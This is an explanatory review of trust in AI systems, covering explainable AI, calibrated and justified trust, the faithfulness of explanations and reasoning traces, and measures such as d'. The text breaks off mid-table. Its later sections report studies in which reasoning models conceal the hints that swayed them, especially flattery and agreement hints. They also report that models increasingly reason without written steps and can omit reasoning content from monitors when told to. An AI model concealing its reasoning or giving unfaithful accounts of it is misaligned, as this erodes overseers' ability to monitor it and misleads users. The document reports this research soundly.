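# Trust in AI Systems: User Attitudes, Past Experience and the Confidence That Explanations Produce

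## What does it mean to trust an AI system, and why were explanations expected to help?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to depend on it when a wrong answer would have consequences. People now take advice from such systems in medical diagnosis, credit scoring and bail decisions, yet nobody can check most of the underlying models by reading them. Researchers in explainable AI, a field that grew quickly after 2016, try to make up for this by partly explaining to users why a system gave its answer. The field's founders hoped that people would then base their trust on how accurate a model really was. But users already have attitudes towards AI, and they remember what they have seen a system get right and wrong.

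In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) asked 76 dermatologists to judge whether magnified images of skin marks showed melanomas or harmless moles. Each doctor judged 16 images twice. The first time, they saw an AI system's diagnosis for each image. The second time, the system also marked the regions it had based its diagnosis on and gave reasons in terms that dermatologists use.

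When one of these doctors looks at a dark patch that the system calls a melanoma, trust is the doctor's willingness to let that diagnosis influence their own. It is a state of mind. Reliance is what the doctor does, such as writing down "melanoma" after leaning towards "mole". Trustworthiness is how well the system does the job, and it can change without the doctor's state of mind changing. This system had a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on melanomas and on moles) of 86.5% on the researchers' internal test images and 76.9% on an external set. A doctor who trusts it as much as 86.5% would justify, but whose patients resemble those in the external set, trusts it too much.

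Trust, reliance and trustworthiness often do not match. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that people may have to rely on a system they do not much trust, and an operator who trusts a machine may lack the time to switch it on. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, note that people often trust untrustworthy models and that some people will not trust even the best model. User confidence is a separate concept, meaning how sure a user feels that the answer is right.

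The dermatologists' balanced accuracy averaged 79.9% with the system's verdict alone and 82.7% with explanations added, a modest gain. Of the doctors, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. They saw the explanations second, on images they had already seen, so a second look may account for some of the difference. The doctors who improved may have become better at spotting the system's mistakes, or they may simply have followed it more often, which helps whenever a system is more accurate than the person using it.

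### Misuse and disuse

Psychologists and engineers worried about trust in machines such as autopilots, alarms and factory controllers long before anyone spoke of explainable AI. People could trust these machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who trusted their autopilot and failed to take over even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty likewise did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship ran aground. In contrast, some paper-mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

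Parasuraman and Riley (1997) distinguished misuse, which is relying on automation too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. They blamed disuse largely on false alarms, which are likely when designers ignore how rare the danger is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault and sounds wrongly in only 1% of normal checks. If a fault turns up once in 10,000 checks, operators will hear about a hundred false alarms for each real one, and they would probably stop rushing to respond. Parasuraman and Riley also described abuse, in which designers and managers introduce automation without thinking about the people who must work with it, and argued that it encourages both misuse and disuse. Writers on AI now mostly speak of overreliance, which is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance, which is rejecting right ones.

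If accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones both count as failures, more trust is a poor goal. Suppose a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and a user accepts 70% of its answers with no sense of which ones are right. This user accepts 14 wrong answers and rejects 24 right ones. If a friendlier screen raises acceptance to 90%, the user rejects only 8 right answers but accepts 18 wrong ones. Lowering trust has the opposite effect, as Visser and colleagues point out about attempts to cure overtrust by making people warier in general. Both kinds of error can fall together only if the user accepts right answers more readily than wrong ones, an ability called discrimination.

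Lee and See's advice to designers was "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." By appropriate they meant trust that matches what the machine can do, which many researchers call calibrated trust. In their account, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which leads to action if time and workload allow. So a designer who wants people to rely on a machine appropriately has to start with what they believe about it, and better information is the obvious tool. Lee and See recommended showing operators the machine's past performance and presenting its intermediate results in a form they could follow. They also noted that the best-performing algorithms can be very hard to understand, and that a simpler, less capable machine might sometimes serve people better because they would know when to use it.

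### What users see as an explanation

In this field, an "explanation" is anything a system shows a user as the reason for its output, and what users see varies a good deal.

The most familiar kind of explanation highlights or weights the model's inputs. The system might mark the regions of an image that counted most, or list a patient's symptoms with a weight for or against the diagnosis. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools*, a systematic review, found image-based explanations in 17 of 26 papers on explainable tools for skin cancer. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) observe in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* that a highlight shows the doctor where the model found its evidence but not why that region mattered. A dermatologist who spots a suspicious feature inside the marked region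 will assume that the model used it, but the model may have responded to a ruler or a surgeon's skin mark in the same place.

Other systems retrieve similar cases, such as earlier skin images that resemble the new one, and let the user compare them. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the answer. For example, a bank's system might report that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had earned £3,000 more. According to *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), one reason people want an explanation is to learn what the system would have done if some fact had been different.

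Written reasons are sentences that make the case for an answer. The skin system gave reasons based on features that dermatologists had taught it to recognise, while a language model can give reasons on any subject by generating more text. A reasoning trace is the text that a language model writes before its answer, which the user may see in full or as a summary. The idea of a trace dates back to early AI systems, which worked by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read. Their programmers built explanations from the record of the inference steps, and that record was the computation itself. A language model's trace is generated text that may or may not accurately describe what led to the answer. The degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

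### From "Why should I trust you?" to "appropriately trust"

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) was one of two documents from that year that did much to tie explanation to trust. It introduced LIME, a method for explaining a single prediction of any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories). Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin distinguished between trusting one prediction enough to act on it and trusting the model enough to deploy it. They wanted explanations to help users with both decisions.

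LIME explains a model's output without examining the model's internal workings. It makes many altered copies of the input, by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of a picture, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a much simpler model, a weighted sum of the words or patches, to those outputs, with copies closer to the original counting for more. Formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the original model, π measures closeness to the original input, L measures how badly g approximates f near that input, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The Ω term favours simpler explanations because readers can't use one with hundreds of weights. The user sees the few words or patches with the largest weights.

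One of the paper's examples shows how accuracy figures alone can mislead. The researchers trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it scored 94.0% on held-out posts from the same newsgroups. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers; 99% of the training examples containing that word happened to be about atheism. On web pages about the same subjects, its accuracy fell to 57.3%. A second classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored lower on the newsgroups, at 88.6%, but higher on the web pages, at 69.0%. Someone choosing by newsgroup score would have picked the first classifier, but after looking at explanations, recruits from an online work platform with no training in machine learning were mostly able to pick the better one.

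In another experiment, explanations rightly reduced trust. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier of wolves and huskies by training it on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the model to work in the real world. Afterwards only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as something the model might be using rose from 12 to 25. This is good evidence that an explanation can expose a flaw when the flaw is easy to picture and the viewer knows what to look for. It is weaker evidence that explanations help people tell good models from bad ones, because the students never judged a good model. Explanations that made people suspicious of every model would have produced the same fall in trust.

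Six months later, DARPA, the agency that funds advanced research for the US military, issued the second document, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016). This call for research proposals sought techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, and it cited LIME as a promising start. One such user might be an intelligence analyst who receives recommendations from an algorithm, many of them false alarms, and must decide which to pursue. The analyst needs to reject bad recommendations as much as accept good ones. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), describe the four-year programme that followed, in which eleven teams built explainable systems and another studied the psychology of explanation. Their diagram of the idea shows a user who first asks "When can I trust you?" and eventually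 knows when to trust the system.

*Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), written by psychologists on the programme, hypothesised that a good and satisfying explanation gives users a good mental model, meaning an understanding of how the system works, and that this understanding leads to appropriate trust and better performance. Each step can fail. A person may be satisfied with an explanation but still understand the system only partly, or understand its method well but have little idea how often it errs. In *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), the same group called the scheme deficient as a psychological model but kept it as a guide to what researchers should measure.

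### How "appropriate trust" became "more trust"

Descriptions of DARPA's explainable AI program did not always specify that trust should be appropriate. Gunning and Aha's abstract begins with systems that users can appropriately trust and ends with teams assessing how well explanations "improve" user trust. The abstract of *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, a 2021 retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, omits "appropriately" and gives the goal as helping users "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" AI. The omission proves little by itself because abstracts are short, and DARPA's evaluation plan did list appropriate trust among the things to measure.

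The LIME paper contains the same ambiguity, even though it showed clearly that an explanation can lower trust. It also describes explanations as a way of "getting humans to trust and use machine learning effectively", provided they are faithful and intelligible. In one example, an image model's top answer for a picture of an acoustic guitar was "electric guitar". LIME showed that the fretboard was responsible, and Ribeiro and colleagues remarked that such an explanation enhances trust in the classifier even when the top answer is wrong, because it shows that the model is not behaving unreasonably. That may be fair as a judgement of the model as a whole, but for someone who has to act on this particular answer, trust has risen when it should have fallen.

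Visser and colleagues report that many researchers who study explainable AI assume, openly or not, that explaining a system increases trust in it. This is known as the explainability-trust hypothesis. In their view, the field concentrated on preventing disuse and neglected overtrust. It had commercial and clinical reasons to do so, since a tool that doctors refuse to use helps no patients, however accurate it is. So researchers came to see a rise in trust as a good result. When Chanda and colleagues tested an earlier version of the skin system in 2024, they reported that explanations significantly raised dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, and took this as a sign that doctors would adopt such tools. Elsewhere in the paper they did refer to "(justifiable) trust in a reliable support system". But a higher average trust rating cannot show whether the trust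 was justifiable, because a user whose trust rose equally for right and wrong answers would give the same rating.

The central claim of explainable AI is therefore that explanations should give people justified trust in a model's accuracy. This is more demanding than showing that people like explanations or feel reassured by them. Trust is justified when people hold it because of evidence about the model's accuracy and would give it up if the evidence showed the model was inaccurate. Trust can be at the right level without being justified. For example, a doctor might be inclined by temperament to accept about four in five of any machine's suggestions, and happen to work with a machine that is right four times in five. The doctor's level of trust would suit that machine, but would not be based on evidence of its accuracy.

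## When is trust in a model justified, and what must an explanation do to justify it?

To rule out trust that is at the right level only by luck, we need an account of what trust should be based on. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, built one from sociologists' definitions of trust between people. Philosophers disagree about whether justified trust requires explanations, or whether explanations even contribute to it.

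### Trust in a contract

In this account, people can trust a model only if they have something to lose. For example, a bank loses money if its credit-scoring model rates an applicant highly and the applicant defaults. A loan officer trusts the model only if they know this can happen, would mind if it did, and depend on the score anyway. An officer who already knows whether the applicant will repay doesn't need the score, so using the model involves no trust.

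A good deal of research asks people whether they trust a model on a trivial task, which Jacovi and colleagues argue measures neither trust nor trustworthiness. They examined seven datasets from ERASER, a collection that researchers use to test explanations of language-processing models. For each, they considered whether the task was laborious enough for people to need help, judging roughly by text length, and whether a mistake would hurt anyone. Only two or three datasets met both requirements. In one of these, the task is to determine from a clinical trial article whether the treatment had an effect.

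To trust the model, the officer must also expect something specific of it. Jacovi and colleagues call this expectation a contract. One contract might be that the scores are accurate, another that the model doesn't treat applicants differently because of their race. A model can meet one contract but not the other, or meet a contract only for the kind of applicant it was trained on. So they insist that anyone discussing trust in a model should name the contract.

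Even the contract of being correct involves more than overall accuracy. Imagine two models that each classify half of all applicants correctly. One guesses at random, while the other is always right about homeowners and always wrong about tenants. If an explanation reveals this pattern, the officer can safely use the second model for homeowners, although its overall accuracy has not changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This comes close to defining trust as the ability to tell those answers apart, rather than as a high opinion of the model.

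### Warranted trust and how to test for it

A model is trustworthy, in these terms, if it can keep the contract. A user's trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness caused it. Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to produce both better models and better-looking interfaces, so a user who is impressed by the interface will often trust a good model. But if the model got worse behind the same interface, this user would trust it just as much. Their trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the model never fails them. Likewise, distrust is warranted if the model's failings caused it.

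The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a model, change how trustworthy it is, for example by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measure trust again. The more trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The doctor who accepts four in five suggestions from any machine would still accept four in five from one that was right half the time, so none of that doctor's trust would be warranted.

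The experiment has gaps. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, point out that trust and trustworthiness both come in degrees, and that a causal link between them does not ensure the right degree of trust. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 80% to 50% and a user's acceptance of its answers falls from 95% to 90%. The user has responded to the change but was too trusting before it and is far too trusting after it. Users also need time and opportunity to notice that the model has changed. If trust does not change over ten easy cases, that may only mean that those cases did not reveal the change in the model.

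Ferrario and Loi also distinguish warranted trust from justified trust, which most authors treat as the same. They describe a physician who stops checking a system's output because a new feature displays summary statistics about its training data. They call this trust warranted but not justified, because the system's trustworthiness may have helped cause it but the statistics are no reason to stop checking. Their ideal is trust that is both warranted and justified, which is what "justified trust" means here.

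### Reasoning and behaviour as sources of trust

Jacovi and colleagues call warranted trust in a model intrinsic when it comes from how the model reasons and extrinsic when it comes from how the model behaves. Similarly, people may trust a doctor who cites respectable studies for a diagnosis, or one who has been right for twenty years.

Intrinsic trust requires the user to understand the model's true reasoning and to find that it matches their own ideas of good reasoning about the task. These ideas can be simple. Most people would agree that the number of commas in a text should not affect a model's conclusions, so learning that the model ignores commas is reassuring. But the user must have some such idea. Small decision trees are among the most readable models, but a layperson can follow every branch of one built for a specialist task and still have no grounds for trusting it, because they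 don't know what the branches should be.

Extrinsic trust can come from an expert's opinion of the model, from watching the model in real use, or from its results on a test set of cases with known answers. This trust is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases have to resemble those the user will meet later, their labels have to be right, and the score has to measure what the contract specifies. The last requirement is hard to meet for a contract such as fairness, because fairness has several formal measures, each capturing a different aspect of it, and no model can satisfy them all.

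Explanations mostly serve intrinsic trust. Whether anyone needs intrinsic trust, given a good enough record, is where the philosophers come in.

### Trust as reduced monitoring

Ferrario and Loi define trust as relying on something without checking it, or while checking it less than one otherwise would. They describe four physicians who use the same diagnostic system. The first has used it many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its internal logic with the engineers, and so checks little, with good reason. The second also believes the system is reliable, but only under supervision, and checks a lot. The third is an enthusiast who has stopped checking because colleagues praised the system or because it is easy to use. The fourth started the job a few days ago, has no view of the system yet and checks everything.

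In this account, an explanation contributes to a physician's trust only if it gives them a justified belief that the system is reliable and that belief leads them to check it less. Ferrario and Loi doubt that explanations in medicine do either. Tests measure how often a system is right, which an explanation of one diagnosis cannot do, and reading an explanation is itself a form of checking. They imagine a dermatologist who disagrees with a system about a skin lesion but hesitates because the system is, on average, more accurate than doctors with the same experience. An explanation then shows that the pixels that mattered most to the system's verdict are far from the lesion, so the dermatologist ignores the verdict. The explanation was useful because the dermatologist was monitoring the system closely.

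Ferrario and Loi think explanations can support a different kind of trust, the patient's trust in the doctor and the system as a pair. If explanations help the doctor catch some of the system's mistakes, the pair becomes more reliable than the system alone. The public can therefore trust medical AI only if it can count on doctors not to rely on the system completely.

Part of this dispute is about the definition of trust. If trust means willingness to depend on a system, the dermatologist's trust in that one verdict fell for a good reason, and the explanation worked as it should. But under either definition, Ferrario and Loi's argument holds for users who check a system less because it explains itself. An explanation that nobody reads critically gives no grounds for checking less. Ferrario and Loi also consider whether a long run of explanations that held up might justify less checking in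 future. They argue that it could, but only if the explanations had helped developers make the system more reliable, and that ordinary testing would then have to establish the improvement.

### Is a good track record enough?

Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma go further in this direction with a position called computational reliabilism. As Ferrario and Loi present it, people are justified in believing a system's results if the process that produces them is reliable, meaning that it yields trustworthy results most of the time. Few people who use a thermometer could explain how it works, but nobody thinks their trust in it is unjustified. Evidence of reliability can come from outside the algorithm. A physician, for example, might compare a system's diagnoses with the ones they would have made unaided.

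A model's record of success should not be dismissed as a reason to trust it, because relying on an explanation instead can be worse. Ferrario and Loi note that physicians may find it psychologically harder to accept a record of success than an explanation. But someone who prefers an explainable model tested only a few times to an opaque one that has succeeded in many more, and more varied, cases is giving weight to the wrong evidence.

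However, a track record covers only the kinds of cases that went into it. The classifier that recognised posts about atheism by a word in their headers had an excellent record until it was applied to web pages, which have no such headers. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, produced the same effect under controlled conditions. They trained small language models on computer-generated school maths problems that took up to 15 operations to solve. Their standard model solved 98.8% of the 15-operation problems, but only 83.3% of those with 20 operations and 58.0% of those with 23.

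A variant of the experiment shows that written solutions can reveal a fault that a model's record of correct answers might hide. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on problems paired with worked solutions to different problems. It answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly, but every solution it wrote was about quantities from some other problem, as anyone who read one would have seen. On longer problems its accuracy fell to around 17%, hardly better than the 15% it could have got by always answering zero.

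Better testing would have exposed this model too, as a reliabilist could point out, since its accuracy was already down to 20% on problems with 15 operations. But testers have to think of the right way to vary the cases, and looking at the model's reasons can help them decide where to start. Even with more testing, a record gives the user only a rate. If a model is right nine times in ten, and the tester can find no group of cases on which it does better or worse, the record supports the wrong answers exactly as much as the right ones. To decide whether to accept a particular answer, the user needs something that varies with the answer, which the right sort of explanation could provide.

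### Three conditions on an explanation

An explanation is also the output of an algorithm, so a user can trust it too much. Natarajan, Binns and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust Explanations to Do What They Say* that every explanation method needs its own contract. If a method is designed to tell rejected applicants what they would have to change, its contract doesn't include revealing the model's errors, and nobody should trust it to do so. They complain that the papers that introduced some of the best-known methods, including counterfactual explanations, set out the mathematics without specifying what the explanations were for. Critics then faulted the methods for failing at tasks that their inventors had never clearly said they were meant to perform.

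If an explanation is meant to help a user decide whether to accept an answer, it has to be faithful, it has to bear on whether that particular answer is right, and the user has to be able to judge it. If any of these is missing, trust can rise without being justified.

Suppose the credit model recommends a loan to the owner of a small shop because of the shop's postcode, but the screen gives six years of steady income as the reason. This explanation is unfaithful because the income played no part in the recommendation. The officer checks the accounts, finds that the income is steady, and trusts the recommendation more, but would have been just as reassured if the postcode rule were worthless.

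Even if the model did rely on six years of steady income, it may rely on the same thing for almost every shop owner it recommends, including those who later default. The explanation would then be accurate, but it wouldn't help the officer tell whether this loan is one of the model's mistakes.

Lastly, suppose the model relied on a large final payment due in the spring on an older loan, after which the shop will have few debts. An explanation that cites this payment is faithful, and the payment matters a great deal. A senior officer would know whether a shop of this kind was likely to get through the spring. A trainee would think the explanation looked sensible, but would find a foolish one about as convincing.

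Probability theory gives a way to state how far an explanation bears on an answer. Call it E when the user finds the explanation convincing. Then:

odds that the answer is right, given E = odds before seeing the explanation × P(E if the answer is right) ÷ P(E if the answer is wrong)

If a system is right in 80 cases out of 100, the odds that a given answer is right start at 4 to 1. If its explanations convince the user for 90% of the right answers and 90% of the wrong ones, the odds remain 4 to 1, however good the explanations feel. If they convince the user for 90% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%, and an unconvincing one lowers the probability to about 36%. The ratio between these two rates can be quite different for the trainee and the senior officer, even when they look at the same screen,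 because it depends on what each finds convincing.

Faithfulness seems not to matter when the reader can check everything the model says. If a language model gives a mathematical proof and the reader can check every line, the proof establishes the result regardless of how the model came up with it. The same is true of a quotation that the reader can look up. But a reader who has checked everything no longer depends on the model and so, by the reasoning of Jacovi and colleagues, no longer needs to trust it. Faithfulness matters when users check only part of an explanation and trust the rest, which is how most people use explanations most of the time.

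### How faithful are explanations of classifiers?

Researchers have worried about unfaithful explanations for about as long as they have been explaining classifiers. LIME and similar methods explain a model with a simpler one, which can match nearly all of the original's outputs while using different inputs. If people in certain postcodes tend to have low incomes, a simple model based on income may closely match the outputs of a credit model based on postcode. Someone who would never approve of lending by postcode would then approve of the credit model, because the explanation mentions only income. Expertise gives limited protection against this kind of mistake. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, came to trust models without warrant.

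Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, tested whether people respond to how faithful an explanation is. Participants had to spot offensive tweets with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some saw no explanation. Others saw four highlighted words in each tweet, either the words that mattered most to the classifier or words picked at random. To confirm that the first kind of highlight was faithful, the researchers ran the classifiers on the highlighted words alone. The result matched the one for the whole tweet at least 97% of the time, compared with 72% to 77% for the random words.

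Accuracy affected trust the most. Every version of the 97% classifier received higher trust ratings than every version of the 76% one, and all versions of the 76% one were rated higher than every version of the 3% one. Explanations never raised the ratings. For the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered the average rating from 2.6 to 2.2, while faithful highlights did not change it. So a bad explanation can reduce trust in a system somewhat, as it should. For the 97% classifier, though, faithful and random highlights lowered the rating equally, from 3.0 to 2.7.

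Participants' behaviour was less reassuring than their self-reports. They had first labelled the same tweets without the classifier, so Papenmeier and colleagues could see when someone switched from a right answer to the classifier's wrong one. With the 97% classifier, this happened in 6% of possible cases without explanations, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. These figures are rough, because the classifier made so few mistakes that each participant had only about one chance to be misled. They still fit the point about relevance, since a highlighted word can be exactly what the classifier relied on and also make its mistake look reasonable.

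The evidence that people marked down bad explanations is also limited, because the bad explanations were random words, which look silly. Papenmeier and colleagues say that researchers still need to test explanations that look meaningful but misrepresent the model. Language models can produce such explanations on any topic.

### How faithful are language models' own reasons?

A language model generates its explanation of an answer in the same way it generates the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt that such explanations are faithful. They are unlikely to come from genuine introspection. Asking a model to explain itself may change the answer it was going to give, so the explanation is no longer about the original decision. A model that tends to agree with its user, or that has invented a fact, may also produce a coherent justification that has little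 to do with the real cause of its answer.

Reasoning traces should do better, since the model writes them before the answer and can use them, and there is good evidence that it does. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested three models on requests for which they included a certain expected item in more than 99% of their responses. Researchers then inserted hints into the reasoning text to steer the models away from that item. With the hints, two Qwen models included it less than 15% of the time. The hints had less effect on DeepSeek-R1, which still included it 26% or 44% of the time, depending on how plausible the hint was. A trace can therefore be a cause of the answer, though it may leave out other causes.

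*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) measured how often reasoning models acknowledge hints that change their answers. Young put hints about the answer into 498 multiple-choice questions and gave them to 12 open-weight reasoning models. The hints included a suggestion that someone favoured a particular answer, visual patterns, and information that the model had apparently obtained improperly. A hint changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

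The omissions were not evenly spread, and the models acknowledged hints that appealed to flattery or agreement only 53.9% of the time. These omissions are especially bad because a user who mentions thinking the answer is B may get back B, along with textbook reasons, and mistake it for an independent second opinion. Users who read only the final answer would usually not learn of the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement, though final answers also tend to be shorter and have less room for it.

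These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Planted hints also test only whether a trace mentions one cause that the researcher already knows about, not whether the rest of the trace is accurate.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a different method and gives a more favourable picture. It had one model predict how another would respond to an altered version of a question, with or without reading the other model's explanation of its original answer. An explanation that describes what really drives the answer should improve the predictions. The explanations did so for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong. The result also held for reasoning traces. Some explanations were badly misleading,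 however. In one dilemma about whether to swerve, swapping the genders of the pedestrians led a model to act against its own explanation, and Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation of the same question. On average, then, these explanations contain real information about the model, but a user deciding whether to trust a particular answer cannot tell from the average whether its explanation is one of the exceptions.

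A model can give unsound reasoning for a right answer, so even a user who doesn't care how the model really worked can't assume that the reasoning is sound whenever the answer is right. In the maths problems of Puduppully and colleagues, a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. In one problem, the number of manatees in a salt marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A solution that added the wrong 21 would still get the right total, and most readers would miss the error. On problems like those in training, right answers nearly always came with valid solutions. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the right answers came with an invalid solution, and more than half of these solutions had no errors of form or arithmetic, only steps that used the wrong quantities.

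Puduppully and colleagues note that they did not measure faithfulness, and their models are tiny by current standards. But their results are worrying for anyone who relies on reading the steps, because the written reasoning became a worse guide just as the problems became less familiar and the answers less reliable. Models trained on solutions with a tenth of the words shuffled also answered about as accurately as the standard model, although none of the solutions they wrote passed the check. Text can therefore help a model reach an answer without being a readable argument for it.

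### What happens when models write less down

A model's written reasons may be wrong or incomplete, and the newest models can also do more of their work without writing it down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks this because developers often use one AI system to monitor another, partly by reading its reasoning. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. This differs from faithfulness, because a trace that leaves out half of what led to an answer may still be enough to catch a system doing something forbidden. But both are at risk when a model needs no written reasoning.

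Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report from AISI's pre-release tests of models that many of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any steps, including problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems that any earlier model had solved this way in these tests would take such a student about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and gives a separate estimate of roughly 15 to 40 minutes.

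Models have also become better at controlling what they write. In March 2026, Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* described a study in which 13 models altered their reasoning as instructed in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving out content when told to, though they still struggle to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. It explicitly told the models to leave things out, and gives no figures on how often they do so in ordinary use. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its reasoning text than the model before it.

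A student who works out a 40-minute problem in their head and then writes three tidy lines may well be right, and the lines may even be true, but they leave out most of what the answer depended on. A reader therefore has little basis for deciding whether to accept the answer. When a model's explanation omits most of its reasoning in the same way, justified trust has to come mainly from checking the answer itself or from the model's record on similar problems. User studies would have to test whether readers judge answers any better when they see the full reasoning trace.

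## How can calibrated trust be told apart from mere confidence?

Asking people whether they trust an AI system is the easiest way to measure their trust, but their answers alone don't show whether that trust matches the system's accuracy. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake with an AI's help, then rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI" from 1 to 7. The average was 4.45 for people who saw only the AI's verdicts and 4.40 for people who also saw explanations. The AI was generally right 86% of the time, but the researchers had chosen reviews on which it was right only half the time. A score of 4.45 could be too low for an AI that is right 86% of the time or too high for one that is right half the time.

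Judging whether trust is calibrated requires comparing it with the system's accuracy, but a questionnaire measures only trust. Nearly 40% of the papers reviewed in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) relied on self-reports. Most commonly, as in the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, researchers varied the system's reliability and checked whether trust ratings changed with it. Chen and colleagues, for example, gave people systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Even when ratings rise and fall with reliability, they don't show whether people trust the system the right amount, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to 80% reliability.

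According to *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), McGrath and colleagues tested a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version of it on AI applications. Scores on both changed when the researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and scores on the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it. Participants in an experiment by Ventura and colleagues (2026) barely distinguished trust from their estimate of the system's accuracy, so a trust rating may be largely a rough guess at accuracy. If so, researchers would do better to ask people to estimate accuracy as a percentage, which can be compared with the system's actual accuracy.

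### Matching on average and matching case by case

A user's average confidence can match an AI's accuracy without helping the user decide which answers to accept. Suppose an AI is right on 80 answers out of 100, and users say after each one how sure they are that it is right. Anna says 80% every time. Ben averages 90% on the right answers and 40% on the wrong ones, which is also 80% overall. Both averages match the AI's accuracy, but only Ben's confidence helps tell the right answers from the wrong ones. A group's average can match the AI's accuracy even when no individual user's does. It would be 80% if half the users were certain of every answer and the other half were 60% sure of every answer.

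Matching trust to an AI's average accuracy is still useful for deciding whether to adopt a system or how much checking to plan for, and sometimes it is the best anyone can do. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which people may learn to spot, from random ones. If all of an AI's errors are random, a user should accept every answer when the AI is more accurate than they are, and none when it is less accurate. Users can match trust to accuracy case by case only if they can see some sign that an answer is wrong. To find out whether users notice such signs, researchers have to look at right and wrong answers separately.

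### Acceptance rates and discrimination

The basic measures of calibrated trust are the share of the AI's right answers that users accept, which should be high, and the share of its wrong answers that they accept, which should be low. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is also useful because it shows how much bad advice users accept, but it depends on how often the AI errs as well as on the user.

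Discrimination combines the two acceptance rates in a measure from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people tell a signal from noise:

d' = z(right answers accepted) − z(wrong answers accepted)

On a bell curve, z for a percentage is the distance from the middle to the point that has that percentage of the area under the curve to its left. It is measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, and is negative for percentages below 50. So z(50%) is 0, z(75%) is about 0.67 and z(90%) is about 1.28.

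The formula assumes that users find some answers more convincing than others and accept those above some threshold. If the convincingness of right answers follows one bell curve and that of wrong answers follows another of the same width, d' is the distance between their middles. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) uses this definition for people working with automated classifiers. A d' of 0 means that the user cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A user who lowers the threshold accepts more right answers and more wrong ones, but d' stays the same.

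A hypothetical AI is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One group of users sees only its answers, and another also sees explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 72 of 80 (90%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 10 of 20 (50%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Correct judgements | 70 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
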